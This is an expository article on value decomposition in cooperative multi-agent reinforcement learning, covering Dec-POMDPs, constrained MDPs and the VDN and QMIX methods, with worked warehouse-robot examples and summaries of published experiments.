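# Value decomposition in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: VDN, QMIX and team constraints

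## Teams that learn from one shared reward, and the limits they may have to respect

Value decomposition is a family of reinforcement learning methods for training several agents that share one reward. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. In the cooperative multi-agent version, the whole team receives a single reward after each step, and each agent has to use it to improve its own behaviour. Value decomposition methods write the team's predicted future reward as a combination of scores, one per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the scores. QMIX combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when one agent's score rises. After training, each agent uses only its own score to choose its actions.

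Many settings where such teams might work also impose limits, such as an energy budget, a ban on collisions or a rule about who may enter which area. Whether teams trained with value decomposition can respect such limits is a newer question than how well they maximise reward.

### From one robot to several

Suppose a few robots in a warehouse carry shelves to packing stations, and the team earns a reward of 1 whenever a shelf arrives. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The *state* $s$ is a full description of the floor at one moment: the position of every robot and shelf, and the charge in every battery.

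Suppose first that a single robot can see the whole state. At each time step it takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. Its *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Given this function, the robot can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

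Q-learning estimates this function from experience. It starts with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each step. The robot first forms a fresher estimate $y$ from the reward it has just received and the best action $b$ open to it in the new state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

It then moves the stored value part of the way towards $y$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y$$

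The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap between the old estimate and the fresher one to close. If the robot has just earned a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has value 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the fresher estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the old estimate is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the stored value rises to 2 + 0.1 × (3.7 − 2) = 2.17. With one agent, full observation and enough exploration, the estimates converge to the true values. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table and is trained to minimise the square of the same gap. VDN and QMIX both use this scheme.

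With several robots, each one sees only its own surroundings. The standard model for this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the textbook version that Amato (2026) gives in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of:

- a set of $N$ agents, a set of states, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
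- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a *joint action* $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, meaning one action for every agent at the same time step;
- a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor.

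Since no robot observes the state, each must rely on its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations. A robot that reacts only to its latest camera image forgets that it found an aisle blocked ten seconds ago, and such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. A robot with four possible observations and three decisions can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different observation histories. With five actions available at each, it has $5^{21}$ possible policies, about 480 trillion, and three such robots have roughly $10^{44}$ joint policies. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time in the worst case. Learning methods therefore look for good policies without guaranteeing the best one.

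### Why one big learner and many separate learners both struggle

The most direct approach treats the team as one agent whose action is the joint action. Q-learning then applies unchanged to the *team value* $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, the expected discounted sum of future team reward after joint action $\mathbf{a}$, given all the agents' histories $\mathbf{h}$. But the number of joint actions, $|A|^N$, grows exponentially with the number of agents $N$. Three robots that can each move in four directions or stay put have $5^3 = 125$ joint actions. Ten such robots have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$, and a learner that enumerates them must search all of them to choose an action and again to compute the target of each update.

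Central control also depends on the network. The controller must receive every robot's observations and send back actions at every step, so a robot that loses its signal behind a steel rack has no policy of its own for choosing what to do.

At the other extreme, *independent Q-learning* has each robot run the single-agent update on its own history and actions, with the team reward as $r$, and treat its teammates as part of the environment. Ten robots now compare five values each, 50 in all. But the shared reward doesn't show which robot earned it. If robot 1 delivers a shelf while robot 2 spins in a corner, both receive 1, and robot 2's update can raise its estimate of the value of spinning. Working out each agent's contribution to the shared reward is called *credit assignment*. It tends to get harder as the team grows, because more of the variation in each robot's reward comes from the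 others' actions.

The teammates are also learning, so each robot's environment keeps changing. Robot 1 may learn that the north corridor is fast at a time when robot 2 rarely uses it. Robot 2 then learns the same thing, the corridor jams, and robot 1's estimates are out of date. These changes can keep independent Q-learning from converging, and Amato calls it an open question which assumptions would guarantee convergence. Even with accurate estimates, two robots that meet head-on could fail to coordinate. Both keeping left and both keeping right may be equally good, and nothing in their separate values prevents one from choosing left and the other right.

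Independent learning still often does well, and methods that train the agents together do not always beat it. The case for training them together rests on tasks where their choices depend heavily on one another.

### Training together and acting apart

Most cooperative methods follow a compromise called *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's data. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and applies the term to any method that trains with information or coordination the agents will later lack.

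For a method that learns values, the compromise works only if the agents' separate choices fit together. Give each agent a *utility* $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, a learned score for its own actions. The utilities satisfy the *individual-global-max* property (IGM), which Son and colleagues formalised in 2019, if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \; \dots, \; \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(h_N, a_N)\right)$$

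In words, each agent's separately best action is part of the jointly best action. Consider two robots that reach a crossing together, with these team values:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −10 | 8 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 5 | 0 |

The best joint action, worth 8, is for robot 1 to go and robot 2 to wait. Suppose robot 1's utilities are 3 for going and 1 for waiting, and robot 2's are 0 for going and 2 for waiting. Each robot picks the action with its higher utility, and these choices form the best joint action, so IGM holds. The chosen utilities don't have to add up to 8, because a utility is not an expected return and IGM concerns only which action ranks highest. Here they add up to 5. If robot 2's utilities were swapped, both robots would go and the team would receive −10.

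IGM makes the maximisation quick to compute. Ten robots with five actions each can find the best joint action with ten separate searches over five utilities, and the training algorithm can use the same shortcut to compute its targets. VDN and QMIX both guarantee IGM by restricting the form of $Q_{tot}$. IGM has two limits. First, the robots can agree on the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$ and still choose badly if $Q_{tot}$ is inaccurate. Second, IGM is defined for one joint history at a time, while $Q_2$ depends only on what robot 2 has seen. If robot 2 should wait when robot 1 is carrying a shelf and go when robot 1 is not, but cannot tell which is the case, no choice of $Q_2$ satisfies IGM in both situations.

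### Adding limits to the objective

The usual way to write down a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Altman set out in 1999. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as an ordinary decision process with one or more extra cost functions $c(s,a)$, each with a threshold $d$. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy $\pi$, and $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of costs. The task is to find the policy that solves

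$$\max_\pi \; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

This is an *average constraint*, a bound on the expected total of a cost over time. A warehouse might require that the robots use at most 40 kWh per shift in expectation. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a kilowatt-hour used at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one used at the start, so the robots can meet a discounted limit and still exceed the actual one late in the shift.

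Constraints can also mean that the best policy has to choose at random. An unconstrained Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, but a constrained problem may not, even with a single agent. Suppose a robot has one trip to make and its expected energy use may not exceed 1 unit. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and uses 2 units, while the slow route earns 4 and uses none. Always taking the slow route earns 4, but tossing a fair coin between the routes earns 7 on average and stays within the limit. Once deployed, VDN and QMIX agents simply pick the action with the highest utility, so they never randomize in this way.

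A constraint on the average allows individual runs to exceed the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a constraint and states that it does not guarantee that every run stays below the threshold. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far runs can exceed the limit. One action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. With damage capped at 5 in every run, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. With only *expected* damage capped at 5, the paper's optimal policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but under the randomised policy about a third of runs exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in six reaches 10 or more.

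A *peak constraint* has to hold at every time step, $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ for all $t$. It suits limits where a single breach can cause harm, such as the load a charging circuit can carry. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes a strict version, which requires the limit to hold at each step with probability 1, from a weaker one, which bounds only the expected cost at each step. If the circuit can carry 12 kW, a policy that draws either nothing or 20 kW with equal chance meets the weaker version, because it averages 10 kW, but trips the breaker half the time. *CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) trains a team under both average and peak constraints, but Amato notes that it enforces the peak limits only in expectation.

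A *probabilistic constraint* bounds the chance that anything goes wrong during a run, for example that the probability of a collision in one shift is at most $\delta = 0.001$. This quantity is not a sum over time steps, which makes it awkward for methods that learn values. The common remedy relies on an inequality that Wachi and colleagues state: the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a cost function. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, so the undiscounted total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, the failure probability is at most $\delta$. (Discounting introduces an error of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which a tighter threshold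 can remove.)

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps within a limit also keeps the failure probability within it, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and a robot gets stuck against a rack for 20 time steps in one shift out of 1,000. Its failure probability meets the limit exactly, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.02, twenty times the limit, so a constraint on expected cost would rule out the policy. The mismatch largely disappears if the run ends at the first failure, because the count can only be 0 or 1.

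Some rules concern the order of events, such as "after visiting the chemical store, a robot must pass the wash station before it enters the food aisle". Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators like "always" and "until". Whether entering the food aisle breaks the rule depends on where the robot has been, so a cost based only on the robot's current position cannot detect a breach. The standard solution, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, is to convert the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the rule, and add the automaton's current state to the state of the problem. Here the automaton needs only three states, for a robot that is clean, contaminated or already in breach. The result can serve as a cost function, or as the basis of a *shield*, a filter that removes unsafe actions before an agent can take them.

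### Limits on one robot and limits on the team

Each kind of constraint can apply to a single agent or to several together.

| Constraint | On one robot | On the team |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Robot 3 uses at most 4 kWh per shift in expectation | All robots together use at most 40 kWh per shift in expectation |
| Peak | Robot 3 never drives faster than 1.5 m/s | Charging robots never draw more than 12 kW between them |
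| Probabilistic | Robot 3 tips over in at most 1 shift in 1,000 | Robots collide with each other in at most 1 shift in 1,000 |
| Temporal logic | Robot 3 passes the wash station before the food aisle | No robot enters the narrow aisle until the robot inside has left |

Some research on safe multi-agent learning gives each agent its own cost function and threshold. This is convenient, but in a cooperative task safety is usually a property of the team, as Aydeniz and colleagues argued in 2025. Some team costs, such as energy use, are roughly sums of individual costs, $c(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i c_i(s, a_i)$. Collision costs can't be split this way, because whether robot 1's move is dangerous depends on where robot 2 is going at the same moment. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that this creates another credit assignment problem, since after a collision the algorithm has to work out how much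 each robot's action added to the risk.

A constraint may apply only to the final policy, or to every policy the agents try while they learn. Learning is much harder under the stricter requirement, and guaranteeing that the agents meet it usually takes extra knowledge, such as a safe policy to start from. Training in a simulator helps because simulated robots can crash without damage, but the policy must still keep within its limits when it runs on real robots.

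As originally designed, VDN and QMIX do not account for any of these constraints, because their training losses only compare the team value with the reward. A designer can still subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward and run either method unchanged, so Yang, Jin and colleagues slightly overstate the problem in *DeCOM* when they say that traditional multi-agent frameworks cannot handle budgets and physical limits. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and a fixed penalty does not guarantee that the trained team stays within a given threshold. What has to be added to value decomposition to make a team respect a stated limit, and does the addition still work with dozens or hundreds of agents?

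## Value decomposition networks: the team value as a sum

VDN is the simplest value decomposition method, and QMIX later kept most of its training procedure. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximated the team value by adding up one utility per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

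Researchers used sums of local values before VDN. In 2001, Guestrin, Koller and Parr used factored value functions to plan for teams, and in 2003, Russell and Zimdars added up the Q-functions of agents with separate rewards. VDN needs only the shared team reward and learns from experience how to divide the value among the agents.

The sum is easiest to justify when the team reward is itself a sum, say one part for robot 1's deliveries and another for robot 2's. The team value then splits exactly into two expected returns. But each return depends on the whole state and on both robots' actions, because robot 2 can block the aisle that robot 1 needs next. VDN replaces each return with a function of only one robot's history and actions, which is exact if the robots never affect one another and an approximation otherwise.

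### From observations to actions

Each agent has a recurrent neural network, which carries memory between time steps so that its output can depend on the whole history $h_i$. In the 2017 version, the agent's latest observation passes through a layer of 32 units and then an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, also with 32 units. The output layer gives one utility for each action. During training, VDN adds the utilities of the actions the agents took to get $Q_{tot}$. The sum has no weights of its own and does not use the state $s$.

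A sum always satisfies IGM. For any joint action $\mathbf{a}$,

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{b} Q_i(h_i, b)$$

because no term on the left exceeds the matching term on the right. If every agent takes its own best action, the two sides are equal, so these actions together maximise $Q_{tot}$.

Finding the best joint action therefore takes $N|A|$ evaluations instead of the $|A|^N$ a central learner needs. The teams that Sunehag and colleagues tested had two agents with eight actions each, so the search takes 16 evaluations instead of 64.

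### The training loop

VDN applies the Q-learning update from the previous section to the sum. After a step with team reward $r$, the fresher estimate of the team value and the loss are

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{b} Q_i^{-}(h_i', b), \qquad L = \Big(y - \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)\Big)^2$$

Here $h_i'$ is agent $i$'s history after the step. The minus sign marks a *target network*, an older copy of the agent's network that the algorithm updates only occasionally. Without this copy, every update would also shift the value the network is trained to match. The algorithm also stores past episodes in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it, so it can reuse old experience and doesn't learn only from the latest, closely related steps. Because the networks have memory, the algorithm has to replay steps in order, and Sunehag and colleagues used sequences of eight steps.

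The following pseudocode simplifies a version by Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*:

```
initialise networks Q_1 ... Q_N and copy them to targets Q_1⁻ ... Q_N⁻
for each episode:
    start with an empty history h_i for every agent
    at each time step:
        each agent takes its best action under Q_i(h_i, ·),
            or a random action with probability ε
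        record the actions, the observations and the team reward r
        add each agent's own action and observation to its h_i
    store the episode in the replay buffer
    sample an episode from the buffer; for each of its steps, in order:
        y ← r + γ · Σ_i max_b Q_i⁻(h_i′, b)      (y ← r at the last step)
        δ ← y − Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)
        adjust the weights of every Q_i to reduce δ²
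    every C episodes, copy Q_1 ... Q_N to the targets
```

After training, each agent needs only its own network to choose its actions.

### How a shared error becomes individual credit

No agent has a reward of its own, so everything it learns comes from the team's error $\delta = y - \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. If $\theta_i$ denotes the weights of agent $i$'s network, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

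The derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so the same $\delta$ reaches every agent at full strength.

In the earlier case, robot 1 delivers a shelf while robot 2 spins in a corner. The numbers here are illustrative, and each utility is a table entry instead of a network output. Robot 1's utility for delivering is 0.6 and robot 2's utility for spinning is 0.2, so the predicted team value is 0.8. The reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the target values of the robots' best next actions are 0.5 and 0.3. The fresher estimate is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.72, so the error is 0.92. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.092 to each utility. This raises the utilities to 0.692 and 0.292, and the predicted team value to 0.984.

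After this update, spinning has gained exactly as much as delivering. The credit separates only over many samples. Consider a one-step version of the problem, in which the team earns 1 if robot 1 delivers and 0 if it waits, whatever robot 2 does. If both robots try their two actions equally often and independently, these utilities fit the rewards exactly:

| | Robot 2 spins (0.25) | Robot 2 drives (0.25) |
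|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 delivers (0.75)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 waits (−0.25)** | 0 | 0 |

Spinning now has no advantage over driving. Robot 1's utility for waiting can be negative even though none of the rewards are, because only the sums of the utilities have to match the rewards. Adding 0.25 to both of robot 1's utilities and subtracting 0.25 from both of robot 2's would fit equally well.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the general solution. They assumed that every agent can infer the state from its own observation and that the agents explore independently. One round of fitting then gives

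$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s, \mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they usually do in the data. The second is a share of the overall average, and the offsets $w_i$ add up to zero across the team. For robot 1's delivery, the formula gives 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, as in the table.

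Only the first term affects how an agent ranks its actions. In a one-step problem, an independent Q-learner converges to the same average, so the sum does not change which action looks best, but it does reduce noise. If robot 2 learns independently, it receives 0 or 1 for spinning, depending on what robot 1 does, and its estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5. Under VDN, robot 1's utilities already account for that difference, so once the utilities fit, the error is zero and robot 2's utilities stop changing. The benefit should grow with team size, because the noise does.

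This works only if the agents' own observations reveal what the reward depends on. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's own state and action predict the team's return. Suppose a delivery counts only while the packing station is open, which is half the time, and only robot 2 can see the light that shows it is open. Robot 1's utility for delivering settles at an average over open and closed hours. Robot 2's utilities rise whenever the light is on, even though it has contributed nothing. This does not distort robot 2's choices, because the light raises the utilities of all its actions equally, but a designer could not use the utilities to tell which robot earned the reward.

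The solution also depends on how often each joint action appears in the replay data. Wang and colleagues constructed a problem with two agents, two states and two actions per agent in which the fitted values grow without bound if the data come from uniformly random actions and $\gamma$ is above 0.8. VDN also diverged on this problem. If the agents mostly follow their current policy and explore little, at least one set of values that yields the optimal policy is stable under the updates. VDN also did poorly when Wang and colleagues trained it on fixed datasets of battles from the video game StarCraft II. A replay buffer can therefore harm training if most of its data come from policies unlike the current one.

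### The 2017 experiments

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on three two-player games in small grid mazes. Each agent could see only two squares to either side and four squares ahead.

- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of the map and score a point for each goal reached at the far end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out.
- In Fetch, they earn 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. The best plan is to alternate, with one agent at the pick-up point while the other is at the base.
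- In Checkers, one agent scores 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, and the other scores 1 and −1. The less sensitive agent should clear away the lemons that block the path and leave the apples to its teammate.

Switch and Fetch each had three maps, which brought the number of tasks to seven. The nine architectures included an independent learner and a central learner that chose among all joint actions. A third baseline gave both agents' observations to a central network but still summed two utilities. The other six were versions of VDN with different combinations of shared weights, identifiers and communication channels. Each architecture trained ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes.

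VDN did much better than the independent and central learners, with or without the extras. The central network with a sum came in between. It had the same information as the other central learner, which suggests that the sum itself helped. The central learner probably didn't fail because of the number of joint actions, since there were only 64. Sunehag and colleagues observed a *lazy agent* problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the other learns to stay out of the way, because its exploration would lower the team's reward.

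Plain VDN had the same problem in Fetch with one corridor, the hardest Fetch map. Sharing network weights between the two agents helped, and when identifiers were added as well, they learned the task perfectly. Adding identifiers also worked better than sharing weights alone in Switch, where agents coordinate more easily if they behave differently. In Checkers, shared weights caused trouble because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

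The communication channels passed the output of one layer of an agent's network to its teammate's network. They made learning harder because each network had more input to process, but they were very useful in Checkers. Agents with channels before the LSTM learned faster than agents with channels after it. A team with such channels needs a working connection after deployment, so it loses part of the benefit of decentralised execution. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) nevertheless adds a communication method to VDN and QMIX.

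In Fetch, the learned utilities also made sense for each agent individually. An agent's utility rose shortly before the agent dropped off an object and fell afterwards, while its teammate's utility did not, even though the reward did not identify which agent had earned it.

All of these results come from teams of two. Sunehag and colleagues expected both alternatives to get worse in larger teams, but left VDN's own scaling to future work.

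### One network for the whole team

Weight sharing, or *parameter sharing*, has since become common practice. All agents use the same network, each with its own history as input, so experience from any agent helps train every agent's utility function. The number of weights barely grows as agents are added.

Two agents that share parameters and have the same history compute the same utilities and take the same action. Two identical robots that meet head-on would both go or both wait. The usual solution is to add an identifier to each observation, typically a list of $N$ zeros with a 1 in the agent's own position. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved that a single policy can then reproduce any set of individual policies, including the optimal ones. Tagged observations from different agents never coincide,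 so the policy can treat each agent's inputs separately.

Training may not find such a policy. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the options in two simple games, one rewarding agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. The table gives average rewards.

| | Different actions, 2 agents | Different actions, 16 agents | Same action, 2 agents | Same action, 16 agents |
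|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| One shared network | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared network with identifiers | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Identifiers helped only a little in the first game and made results worse in the second. Tessera and colleagues found that when agents have similar observations but need different actions, their updates pull the shared weights in opposite directions. To address this, they use a second network that generates separate weights for each agent from its identifier. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) targets the same tendency towards identical behaviour by letting each agent scale parts of the shared weights differently. The figures in the table come from a method that learns policies directly, so VDN might do better or worse, but updates can conflict in any shared network.

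Sharing also lets a trained policy run in a larger team. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, treated every cell of a physics simulation's grid as an agent that decides whether to split into finer cells. They trained a shared network with VDN's loss on a grid that started at 16 × 16 cells, then ran it on a 64 × 64 grid, which has sixteen times as many cells, and it still refined sensible regions. This is only partial evidence that VDN scales, because the agents exchange information with their neighbours and did not have to learn in the larger team.

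How well the sum works depends on the task as well as team size. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) used VDN with shared weights and agent identifiers to plan repairs for four-component systems, with one agent per component. They compared the best of ten training runs with a near-optimal central planner. When the system needed all four components to work, VDN's expected cost was 746.64 and the planner's was 747.54, a difference within sampling error. When the system needed only one working component, VDN's expected cost was 58.18, about 15% higher than the planner's 50.41. In that system, the value of repairing one component depends on whether another still works, and the sum has no term for this dependence.

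## QMIX: the team value as a monotonic mixture

VDN gives every utility the same weight in every situation. QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network whose weights change with the state, with the restriction that the team value may never fall when an agent's utility rises. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this restriction is enough for the agents to choose separately and still reach the joint action with the highest team value. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on more tasks, and the results changed the explanation of why it works.

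### The three networks

Each agent has an *agent network* much like VDN's. It takes the agent's latest observation and previous action, keeps memory in a 64-unit recurrent layer, and outputs one utility per action.

The *mixing network*, or mixer, turns the utilities of the actions the agents took into the team value. It has one hidden layer, with 32 units in the main experiments. For hidden units $k$,

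$$Q_{tot} = b(s) + \sum_k v_k(s)\, f(z_k), \qquad z_k = c_k(s) + \sum_i W_{ki}(s)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $W_{ki}$ and $v_k$ are weights, and $c_k$ and $b$ are biases. The function $f$ is the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number $z$ into $e^z - 1$.

*Hypernetworks*, which are networks that output the weights of another network, compute all the mixer's weights and biases from the state $s$ at every time step, so the mixer has no trained weights of its own. The hypernetworks for $W$ and $v$ end with an absolute value, which keeps these weights non-negative.

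The reason for that step is visible in the effect of one utility on the team value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \sum_k v_k(s)\, f'(z_k)\, W_{ki}(s)$$

The slope $f'$ is 1 for positive inputs and $e^z$ for negative ones, so it is always positive. If $v$ and $W$ are never negative, the whole expression can't be negative. A bias shifts $z_k$ or adds a constant to the output, which can make the slope steeper or flatter but can't change its sign, so the biases may take any value.

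Hypernetworks let the team value depend on the state in any way. They also let the state set how much each utility counts, so that robot 1's utility can count more when it carries the last shelf. If the state were instead an ordinary input to the mixer, alongside the utilities, the non-negative weights would apply to it too, and the team value could never fall when a state input rose. But more blocked aisles should be able to lower the team value, and no direction of change in a robot's position on the floor is inherently better.

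Rashid and colleagues chose ELU over the more common rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for every negative input. Because the weights are non-negative, negative utilities tend to make $z_k$ negative. If every $z_k$ is negative, rectified units would pass no gradient to any agent.

### One training step

QMIX keeps VDN's replay buffer, target networks and random exploration, but the buffer also has to store the state. For each time step in a sampled episode, the algorithm does the following:

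1. It runs every agent network on that agent's observation and previous action, and reads off the utility of the action the agent took.
2. It feeds the state to the hypernetworks, which output the mixer's weights and biases.
3. It passes the utilities through the mixer to get $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, s)$.
4. It repeats the process for the next time step with the target networks, using each agent's best action $a_i^*$, and computes $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}^{-}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}^*, s')$.
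5. It adjusts the agent networks and the hypernetworks together to reduce $L = (y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, s))^2$.

With the error $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$, the gradient for agent $i$'s weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\,\frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Only the middle factor differs from VDN, where it always equals 1. In QMIX it depends on the state and the utilities, so the same error can change one agent's utility a lot and another's hardly at all.

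After training, the agents need neither the mixer nor the state. The mixer's first layer has 32 weights per agent, so a mixer trained for ten robots cannot be used with eleven without changes.

### Why monotonicity is enough for IGM

Let $a_i^*$ be the action with agent $i$'s highest utility, and start from any joint action. Switch agent 1 to $a_1^*$ and leave the others alone. Agent 1's utility rises or stays the same, so the team value cannot fall. Then switch agent 2, and so on through the team:

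$$Q_{tot}(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2), \dots) \le Q_{tot}(Q_1(a_1^*), Q_2(a_2), \dots) \le \dots \le Q_{tot}(Q_1(a_1^*), \dots, Q_N(a_N^*))$$

The joint action in which every agent takes its own best action therefore maximizes the team value, though other joint actions may tie with it if some weights are zero. The search in step 4 needs only $N|A|$ utilities, as in VDN.

IGM does not require monotonicity, as the two robots at the crossing in the first section show. Their utilities satisfied IGM, and robot 1's utility was higher for going than for waiting. But when robot 2 goes, the team value is 5 if robot 1 waits and −10 if it goes, so switching to the action with the higher utility lowers the team value by 15. QMIX can't represent this table, even though utilities exist that would lead both robots to the right choice.

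### A mixer worked by hand, and the two-step game

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game to distinguish QMIX from VDN. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games the pair will play in the second. In the safe game, the team earns 7 whatever the agents do. In the risky game, each agent chooses A or B. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

A mixer with a single hidden unit can handle both. (These weights are illustrative.) Give each agent a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, and let the hypernetworks output the following mixer in the risky game:

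$$Q_{tot} = f(7Q_1 + 7Q_2 - 7) + 1$$

- If both agents choose A, the hidden unit receives −7 and the team value is $e^{-7} - 1 + 1$, or about 0.001.
- If one agent chooses B, it receives 0 and the team value is 1.
- If both choose B, it receives 7 and the team value is 8.

In the safe game, the hypernetworks can output weights of zero and an output bias of 7.

In the same mixer, the derivative $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$ scales the update to each agent's utility. Suppose agent 1's utility for B has only reached 0.9, and both agents choose B. The predicted team value is 7.3, the reward is 8 and the episode ends, so the error is 0.7. The derivative is 7 for both agents. With a learning rate of 0.005 and the mixer held fixed, each utility rises by 2 × 0.005 × 0.7 × 7 = 0.049, and the prediction rises to 7.986. If both agents choose A instead, the derivative is $7e^{-7}$, about 0.006, and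 an error of the same size barely changes the utilities.

A sum of per-agent values can't exactly fit the payoffs of the risky game. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, its closest fit is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. They used completely random actions so that poor exploration could not explain a failure.

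| | True value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: choose the safe game | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step: choose the risky game | 7.92 | 6.35 | 7.92 |
| Risky game: both choose A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| Risky game: only agent 2 chooses B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Risky game: only agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Risky game: both choose B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN ranks the actions in the risky game correctly and would earn 8 if it reached that game. But it estimates the game's best outcome at 6.51, below the 7 available in the safe game, and this estimate becomes the training target for the first step. Agent 1 therefore chooses the safe game. An inaccurate team value can lead to a worse choice one step earlier, even when IGM holds and the agents would choose well in the later step.

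Versions of QMIX with parts removed show that non-linear mixing mattered here. A mixer without the hidden layer earned 7, the same as VDN, and so did VDN with an added term that depends on the state. A non-linear mixer with fixed weights earned 8. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues also found that QMIX estimated the highest payoff much more accurately than VDN in random one-step games with two to four agents.

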